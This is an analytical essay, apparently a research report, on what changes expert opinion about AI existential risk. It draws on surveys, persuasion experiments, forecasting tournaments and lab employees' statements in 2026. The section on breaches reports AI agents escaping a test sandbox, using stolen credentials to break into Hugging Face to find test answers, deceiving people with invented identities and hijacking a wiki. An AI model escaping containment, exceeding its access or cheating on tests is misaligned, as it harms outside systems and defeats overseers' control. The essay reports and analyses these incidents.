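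Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity with the term therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance in these opinions (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

Even that figure is uncertain. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.05 and −0.40, so familiarity with the term might account for almost none of the variance or for as much as 16%. Field's conclusion describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, which these numbers don't support. The paper's percentages also rest on small head counts. Among people familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41%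 of the rest. If the first group is the 21% in the table, it has about 23 people in it, and the 12-point difference amounts to about three of them.

### Are cartoonish versions to blame?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that public discussion often features "cartoonish versions" of the concerns, such as the Terminator, while even experts rarely discuss the technical literature.

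The survey cannot test this directly because it had no question about where respondents got their idea of AI risk. Some of their written comments mention the caricature. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". This person had evidently encountered the caricature and rejected it, but the comment doesn't show whether they knew a better version of the argument. Another respondent wrote that large language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives", which denies a premise of the full argument.

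The causation could also run the other way. A researcher who already suspects that AI is dangerous has a reason to read Bostrom and learn the vocabulary, while one who finds the idea silly will probably read something else. Field's data also show why it is risky to infer a cause here. The most worried respondents were slightly *less* familiar than others with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works.

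A handful of safety researchers may also be producing most of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers also know the terms, because they use them at work. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-step familiarity scale, and that knowing the term made no difference at all to anyone else's opinion. The correlation across the whole sample would still be roughly

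0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.76) / (1.4 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18.

The first two numbers are the shares of safety researchers and of everyone else, and the next two are the gaps between the two groups in familiarity and in opinion. The bottom line has the standard deviations of the two sets of answers. Field reports the 1.19, and the 1.4 is an estimate from the percentages in the table. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it depends on them, but the paper doesn't include that calculation.

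Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed with the conclusion of the instrumental convergence argument, that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. Only 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", so at least one in seven accepted the conclusion without knowing the term. Some may have worked the argument out for themselves. Others may have got the idea from films, since both HAL and Skynet resist being switched off. The statement's wording is closer to the films than to Bostrom, who avoided the word "drive".

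Safety researchers agreed with that statement only slightly more than academics did (3.71 against 3.35). The two groups were much further apart on whether people "can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly (1.29 against 2.93). Unfamiliarity with the claim about self-preservation therefore explains little of the gap between them. They differ more over whether people could still intervene, which was also LeCun's main disagreement with Stuart Russell.

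Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People with the tool view tended to think that AIs won't have their own goals, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. People with the agent view expected AIs to develop self-preservation and wanted researchers to be concerned. These beliefs correlated with whether people wanted AGI to be built. Those who thought we should build it soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, compared with 1.8 for those who thought we should never build it. A general attitude to the technology may explain both answers, and a person could have that attitude before reading anything about alignment.

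Field argues that sceptics don't fundamentally reject the premises, citing the 77% of respondents who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are consistent, and learning another term wouldn't necessarily change the minds of people who accept both.

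### Five minutes of reading

An experiment can avoid the problem of worried people reading more, and Field included one in the survey. Software randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, each taking less than five minutes to read:

- an extract from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the 2014 text that AI Impacts had summarised for its own respondents;
- an extract from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies;
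- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness";
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Russell's text was the best received, but none of the four texts clearly changed respondents' opinions. Field found a slight shift towards concern that could easily have been chance, and the emotional scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article.

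Field takes this as a sign that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. The result would look the same if the texts worked a little and the sample was too small to show it. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey, which leaves about 22 for each text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts, the difference has to be at least about

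2.8 × *s* × √(2/22),

where *s* is the standard deviation of people's changes in opinion. The paper doesn't give *s*, but 0.75 of a point would be a reasonable guess for answers on a five-point scale. The smallest difference Field could reliably detect would then be 0.6 of a point. Academics and safety researchers were 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated, so five minutes of Russell would have had to close more than a third of that gap.

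Few texts achieve anything like that. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) cites several reviews of persuasion research in which changing a message's design had consistently small effects. Field's null result is good evidence that a short extract doesn't convert most sceptics. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, and it is even weaker evidence about the full argument, which nobody can present in five minutes. The experiment also didn't compare a fair version with a caricature, because no group read a caricature.

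Readers' objections may be the most useful evidence. Several readers criticized the reasoning they had read. One complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, adding that if Moore's law continued for ever, transistors would eventually be smaller than the Planck length, the smallest meaningful distance in physics. Another compared a forecast of rapid improvement to Ray Kurzweil's argument that computers will match the brain once they have as many transistors as it has neurons. The forecast has held up better than these readers expected, but they had rejected an argument that a defender really made.

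### What machine-learning researchers like to read

Gates and Burns (2022) gave an earlier group far more to read. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they showed eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers who had papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. The readings and talks took about three and a half hours altogether, and participants rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Vael Gates had interviewed 97 researchers earlier in 2022.

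Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI" came first, followed by Gates's own talk about the interviews and Sam Bowman's essay on why language researchers should engage with safety. Next were pieces by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and by Russell, then a talk by Paul Christiano, then Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although Carlsmith, a philosopher, sets out the argument more completely than any of the others.

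Participants' criticisms help explain the order. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers. They noted that people in effective altruism tend to love the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, which did badly with these participants.

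Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum proposed the less comfortable explanation that participants may have preferred the texts that made no alarming claims. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith are the most direct about it. One reader wrote that the problem was "the content itself" more than its presentation.

Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, since it is all about alignment and existential risk and still came second. But participants knew Gates was running the study, and Gates had not yet paid them. Gates thought this made little difference because participants criticised the materials freely. They also saw all the authors' names, so a famous name may have made the same claim sound more scientific. One reader suggested swapping the names to test this. Everyone had the same suggested reading order,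 which put Carlsmith before Cotra, Christiano and Gates, so earlier texts could have influenced the ratings of later ones.

Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of these texts changed anyone's mind, so the study can't show whether they did. It does count against the idea that researchers only need to see the argument laid out properly, because these researchers rated the carefully laid out version lowest. Their demand for empirical evidence was reasonable, and writers in 2022 had much less of it to offer than they do now.

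### Four months of argument for money

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people with opposing views much longer to try to persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other threats, and the rest superforecasters. They worked in teams, where they made their own forecasts, explained and debated them, and then revised them. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

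At the end of the forecasting tournament, the median AI expert still gave a much higher probability of extinction from AI (3%) than the median superforecaster (0.38%). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds about any of the risks. The institute later brought together 22 worried and sceptical participants for a project on AI alone, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and again neither side changed its views much.

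Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider why in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Ideal reasoners who share their evidence should move closer together, so the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. Karger and colleagues argue that it is less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about events so distant that they wouldn't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was, a mistake much like the one alignment researchers made about their colleagues in AE Studio's survey.

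Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format, which required them to argue in comment threads. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. This participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and gradually lost motivation. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. According to figures that readers quoted from the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Four months of written debate didn't produce agreement, but a series of good conversations might have done better.

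Caricature probably doesn't explain the failure, because the sceptics' objections were about what would happen if a dangerous AI existed. The most common was that killing nearly everyone is very difficult. The tournament counted AI as causing extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and several teams pointed out that more people than that live in places so remote that an AI would have no reason to hunt them down. One team wrote that even a paperclip maximiser would be unlikely to search every small island. This is a good objection to a forecast of literal extinction, but it doesn't affect the claim that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, which the question didn't cover.

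Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under this assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

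Both groups underestimated how fast AI would advance. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

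The superforecasters should therefore have let the experts persuade them about the speed of progress. The results don't show whether they should also have accepted the experts' view of the danger. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no relationship between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk.

### An evening at Harvard

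The clearest change of opinion in these studies was among people who chose to hear the argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The talk lasted about 13 minutes and was followed by a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

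The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them and six lowered them. The size of the change depended on how much they had already heard or read about the arguments.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
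|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

All four groups started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry doesn't explain why the experienced groups' estimates didn't change. The simplest explanation is that they already knew the argument. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may also have better appreciated the counterarguments. For example, Kestin had asked whether language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

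The people in this audience were not AI researchers. Half of them worked outside academia, 13 were retired, and only eight were faculty members or academic researchers. "Expert level" referred to how much people had heard about the arguments, so it could include someone who had never trained a model. Nobody identified any lab staff among them. People who go out on a weekday evening to hear arguments that AI could kill everyone are also unusual, and this audience already put the risk at about 50%, while AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5% on a similar question. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the audience's estimate.

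The study had no comparison group, and people answered the second survey right after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also one of the paper's two authors. Confidence rose most among those who had known only a little beforehand, perhaps because they had understood the argument, or perhaps only because they had just heard a confident person explain it. Kestin and Soares didn't follow up with participants. Gates did follow up with the 2022 interviewees, 51% of whom reported some lasting effect on their beliefs.

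A generous assumption is that the talk would affect a machine-learning researcher as much as it affected the newcomers at Harvard. Their move from 50% to 62% multiplied the odds by about 1.6, which would take a researcher from 5% to about 8%. That is a real change, but not enough to turn a sceptic into an activist. Lab researchers would probably move less. Everyone Field's team interviewed in 2025 regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, so they are more like the people in the last two rows of the table, where seven of 42 moved up and three moved down.

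### Do straw men work?

These studies tested whether a fair version of the argument makes people more worried. The caricature hypothesis is true only if an unfair version also makes them *less* worried, and experiments have tested that only on other topics.

Younis describes one of the first experiments, by George Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman in 2009. Participants read statements by two fictitious political candidates and said which they preferred. In some versions, one candidate's statement included a straw man. Across the whole sample, the straw man made no difference. It did help the candidate who used it when participants believed the election was in a distant state, but not when they believed it was in their own. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. Bizer and his colleagues concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't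 inclined to think carefully about the message.

Later experiments suggest that straw men can backfire. In studies by Jennifer Schumann and colleagues, people agreed less with a speaker who misrepresented an opponent than with one who gave a comparable fair reply. However, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) found that straw men are more acceptable when they distort an opponent's reasons than when they distort the conclusion. Many caricatures of AI risk distort the reasons. For example, LeCun and Zador's article correctly reported that some people fear an AI takeover but misstated why they fear it.

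Younis's own experiments used short dialogues about which of two charities deserved a donation. One speaker gave two arguments, and the other restated them fairly, misrepresented them or ignored them before making a case for the other charity. Two hundred people rated how trustworthy the second speaker was, and another 200 rated how reasonable the reply was. On seven-point scales, misrepresentation lowered trustworthiness ratings by 0.35 to 0.39 of a point and reasonableness ratings by about 0.7 of a point. Speakers who restated the arguments fairly were rated no more trustworthy than those who ignored them, so critics probably gain little trust by summarising the other side accurately.

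Participants in Younis's experiments had just read the original arguments, so they could see that the reply distorted them. Someone who reads that an AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster usually has no original to compare it with. The experiment is therefore a good model of the 2019 Facebook exchange, where Russell was present to correct the record, but a poor model of a remark at a conference. Sympathetic listeners may not look for the original. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone note in *Fallacies and biases* that people tend to accept political arguments that support their ideology and reject evidence against it.

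The difference between the nearby and the distant election is the result most relevant to experts. A frontier-lab researcher wondering whether their own work is dangerous has good reason to think carefully, so a toaster comparison should have little effect. It might work better on a specialist in medical imaging who thinks that AGI has nothing to do with them. Many researchers may feel that way, since 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If AI researchers react as the 2009 participants did, caricatures would mostly influence people outside the frontier labs. But those participants were choosing between imaginary politicians, and nobody appears to have run such an experiment with AI researchers.

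It would not be hard to test whether learning the full argument changes researchers' minds. An organiser could randomly give researchers either a fair summary of the argument or a caricature of it, ask how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then show everyone the full argument and ask again. If the caricature makes researchers less worried, the group that read it should give lower estimates at first. If it does so because they misunderstand the argument, reading the full version should close the gap. Detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 250 people in each group, or 500 in total. AI Impacts got answers from more than five times that many in 2023.

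## What changed opinion inside the labs between 2023 and 2026?

No published experiment has tested frontier-lab staff in this way. But since 2023, many people who build advanced AI have said publicly what worries them, and a few have described changing their minds. They may have been responding to good arguments, sudden gains in what AI can do, incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, or colleagues who spoke up first.

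### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and that he no longer thought so. In other interviews that month, he explained that he had assumed for decades that making neural networks more like the brain would make them work better, but GPT-4 made him think they might already learn better than brains do. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person has. Thousands of copies of a model can also learn different things and share them almost instantly, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

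These are reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, not reasons to think it would be dangerous, which Hinton had long believed. In a 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, Hinton said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and he admitted that he found the prospect of discovery too sweet to give up. The profile appeared eight years before he left Google, so we don't have to rely on his memory to see that mainly his timeline changed.

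Hinton's estimates of the danger have varied since then. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, putting the existential threat at more than 50%. He said in 2024 that he usually gives a lower number because other people think the risk is smaller. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). These figures cover different periods and outcomes, so they don't show whether he has become more or less worried.

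Yoshua Bengio worked at a university, not a frontier lab, but he has described more fully than Hinton how he resisted the arguments. He knew them well by 2019, when he defended Stuart Russell's concerns to Yann LeCun on Facebook. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, he concluded that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He wrote on his blog in August 2023 that this was hard to accept because it meant questioning his own role and the value of his work. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that autumn, he asked why he and Hinton hadn't thought about the danger earlier. He suspected the obstacle was psychological, because people don't like discovering that their life's work may be dangerous.

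Both men had dismissed the risk despite knowing more than the Terminator version. Bengio knew the full argument, but it took new AI capabilities to make him act on it. His explanation of his earlier resistance is harder to check, because people who change their minds may remember their old doubts as less reasonable than they were. In 2019 many well-informed people thought human-level AI was decades away. Bengio's experience also doesn't show that today's sceptics are avoiding an unpleasant truth, since some of them have answered the argument in detail.

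### What 1,171 employees signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

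The website lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported a slightly higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want to be able to slow down later if they have to, but "don't want a pause".

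A signature therefore doesn't show what someone's P(doom) is. The statement mentions loss of control but not extinction, and people could sign it for different reasons, as with the 22-word statement of 2023. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign because the tools would be worth having even against a small risk, while someone who puts it at 90% could refuse because asking for tools doesn't go far enough.

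The signatories' comments show this variety. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that humanity must slow the race "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, worried about the liberties of the free world and everyone's prosperity.

Several commenters were struck by how fast AI was improving. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, and still found the recent pace "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan had worked in AI for a decade and kept being surprised "no matter how often I update my predictions". Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited vulnerabilities in real software. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models to arrive every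 couple of weeks and to make misuse and misalignment significantly more consequential.

Rahtz and Chan come closest to describing a change of mind, and like Hinton, they were responding to what AI could do. But only 76 signatories, about 6%, left comments, so the comments don't show why most people signed. David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 interview study, guessed that many had "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

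John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed for a different kind of reason. He said the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters to executives who would slow down only if their rivals did, because each has to believe that the others are willing, and that the others believe the same of them. A public list of names can help create these beliefs in a way that private worry can't, however widespread it is.

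Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. He was trying to change what his colleagues knew about each other, which could affect what the labs do even if nobody became more worried about AI.

### Coxon's resignation

Several events in early September may have raised concern inside the labs. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday and announced that Sunday that it had created an "automated research intern". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same day that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

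That evening Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, but he didn't call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

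Coxon's claim about his colleagues is more relevant to what lab researchers believe. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

He named nobody, and outsiders can't check private conversations. One known example of such softening is Hinton, who habitually quoted a lower number than his own, although he had left Google by then. Executives may well have moderated their tone, but they had not kept the danger secret. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and Amodei had publicly estimated the chance of a catastrophe.

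Less than an hour and a half after Coxon's first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Other researchers made statements over the following weeks. The table includes posts reproduced by Zeteo, a post by Aidan Clark quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), and video testimonials described in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

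| Researcher | Job in September 2026 | View |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic; formerly DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among her peers |
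| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Doesn't know his probability of literal extinction, but finds the pace terrifying |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | Would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | Alignment research engineer, OpenAI | The labs are racing each other "kind of blindfolded" |
| Aidan Clark | Vice-president of research, OpenAI | Wonders "for the first time" whether things are moving too fast, but isn't sure |

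Only Hubinger and Nanda gave numbers. Clark was the only one who described changing his mind, and his post is good evidence that at least one senior person outside the safety teams had done so. He wrote it a few hours before Coxon's, so Coxon's post can't have prompted it. Hubinger's worry was not new, since he co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, but he too had worked on the problem for years.

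Coxon may not have changed his mind at the labs either. Ben Goertzel, who is hostile to the AI risk movement, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was worried before he worked on a frontier model. He cites a 2021 fellowship at a London "college of political technology" and a 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from a programme for people interested in the long-term future. Some of this is second-hand, and a scholarship doesn't prove what its recipient believed. But if Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is better evidence of how worried people act than of why they become worried.

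### Speaking up without changing one's mind

The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, borrows the term "preference cascade" for what happened after Coxon's posts. In such a cascade, each person who says what they think makes it easier for the next to do the same, so people who have been worried for years can all start talking in the same week.

A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how abruptly people can start speaking out. Suppose a company has 100 worried employees. The first will speak out regardless, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up speaking. Now suppose the second employee waits for two people instead of one. Then only the first employee speaks. The employees are just as worried as before, but the company appears to have a single eccentric rather than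 a revolt.

This would help explain why earlier resignations had less effect. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. According to paddo, Leike's post reached about 6 million people and Sharma's about 1 million, compared with 169 million for Coxon's. Paddo attributes the difference to the current employees who agreed with Coxon. The timing probably also helped, since Coxon resigned two months after the most alarming AI incident to date and on the same day as a famous mathematical proof.

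The 2025 interviews with lab researchers also suggest that what people said publicly changed more than what they believed, since researchers were already regularly discussing recursive self-improvement at work. The public learned about these discussions in September 2026, at least a year after they began.

Some reports changed what the researchers had said. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but paddo summarized this as "this decade". Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, but Stanciuc described the company as "not on a path" to a solution. The Associated Press made Coxon sound milder in a story that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), in which he warns that "some" people working on AI believe it could threaten human life. Zeteo's headline said nine experts were warning that AI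 "Could Kill Us All Very Soon", although one of them, Wolfe, had declined to put a probability on extinction.

### Washington's answer

When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." Constantin reports that he worried instead about losing the race with China, in which he thought the United States was about a year ahead. Trump gave no reason for dismissing the danger, so it's unclear whether he had rejected a caricature or the full argument.

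His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued against a pause two days earlier on the grounds that China would not pause either. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is high could agree with this objection, since it is about the remedy. It also resembles the reasoning Coxon attributed to Anthropic, where he said people understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly.

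Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed, according to paddo. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, while Amodei's essay the day before had proposed pacing development without halting it. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerated how much the problem was purely one of coordination.

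### The breaches

Two months before Coxon resigned, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to Nolan. They then used stolen credentials and other exploits to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Defenders of the risk argument could cite this incident instead of a hypothetical robot.

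Anthropic announced breaches by its own models about a week after OpenAI did. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes two further cases. In one, agents used invented human identities to deceive people during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the other, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board, and created an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter.

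Only some explanations of why people spoke out mention the breaches. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't, although Nolan reports that the Hugging Face breach had caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. According to paddo, Amodei's essay opens with the Hugging Face agents and recursive self-improvement as its two concerns. But Coxon told CNN that he was less afraid of what current models can do than of people using AI to make AI more intelligent. The breach seems to have added urgency for people who were already uneasy. It may have changed more minds outside the labs, since Reuters dates the growth in public alarm to July.

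People disagree about whether the incidents count against the tool view, in which AI is a controllable instrument. Yudkowsky and Soares see the incidents as the actions of agents, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes "autonomous swarms" that acquired resources and investigated their own mortality. Moody takes the incidents seriously but calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue for tighter oversight rather than panic.

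The Hugging Face breach counts against the simplest tool view, in which software does only what people tell it to, because nobody told the models to break into another company. They were trying to pass a test, and internet access and stolen credentials helped them do it. This is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work, and it required no hatred or wish for freedom. The breach is much stronger evidence than the 2023 story about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, because this time no person suggested the plan.

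But the breach doesn't refute a more careful version of the view that AI is a tool. The models were pursuing a task people had set, and Nolan's account doesn't show that they had lasting goals of their own. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model. LeCun could reasonably say that engineers had found a dangerous fault and begun to correct it, as they did with early jetliners. Russell could reply that he had predicted this fault, and that people may not be able to correct it in a more capable system.

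### Who spoke, and who stayed silent

The people who spoke out in 2026 chose to do so, and some, including Hubinger, Nanda and Ceron Uribe, work on AI safety, which attracts people who are worried about AI. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected the video testimonials. Even a company where few employees feared extinction could produce this many quotations. If it had 3,000 employees and one in twenty feared extinction, there would be 150 people who could speak out.

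Coxon's short time at Anthropic also weakens his evidence about the company. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Others report that he had been there for four months, but if he joined in July, as paddo also reports, it was ten weeks at most. He had much longer to observe OpenAI. Wang, who has worked at both DeepMind and Anthropic, usefully supports Coxon's claim, but people's peers tend to share their interests.

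Money could distort these statements in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and many employees own equity. An employee might stay quiet to protect the value of that equity or, as critics who call the warnings hype suspect, talk up the power of the technology. Thomas promised to give up his equity for a better chance of survival, but making that promise did not require him to give up anything. Coxon did give up his equity, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. Anthropic's plan to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence of belief, because companies list many risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

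Most lab employees have said nothing in public, and their silence is hard to interpret. Some may fear for their jobs or be bound by confidentiality agreements. In the testimonials, employees complained that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Others may think the danger is exaggerated. At Anthropic, they also had a reason to keep quiet in September 2026, because the head of alignment science and the chief executive had both just sided with Coxon.

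## What do well-informed opponents still disagree about?

Several of the lab employees who spoke out in September 2026 had known the arguments for years, and some people who think the danger is exaggerated have also known them for years. When both sides have read the same texts and can repeat each other's reasoning, their disagreement can't come from a caricature. It shows which parts of the full argument are most open to doubt.

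### DeepMind's answers to "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 claims about why he expects the first AI systems far more capable than people to kill everyone. Later that year, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with each claim. All eight had read the original list, and they gave their own views rather than the company's. Their ratings are evidence of what a few specialists at one frontier lab thought before ChatGPT. They are weak evidence about the lab's other staff, because people who choose to work on alignment are probably more worried than most AI researchers.

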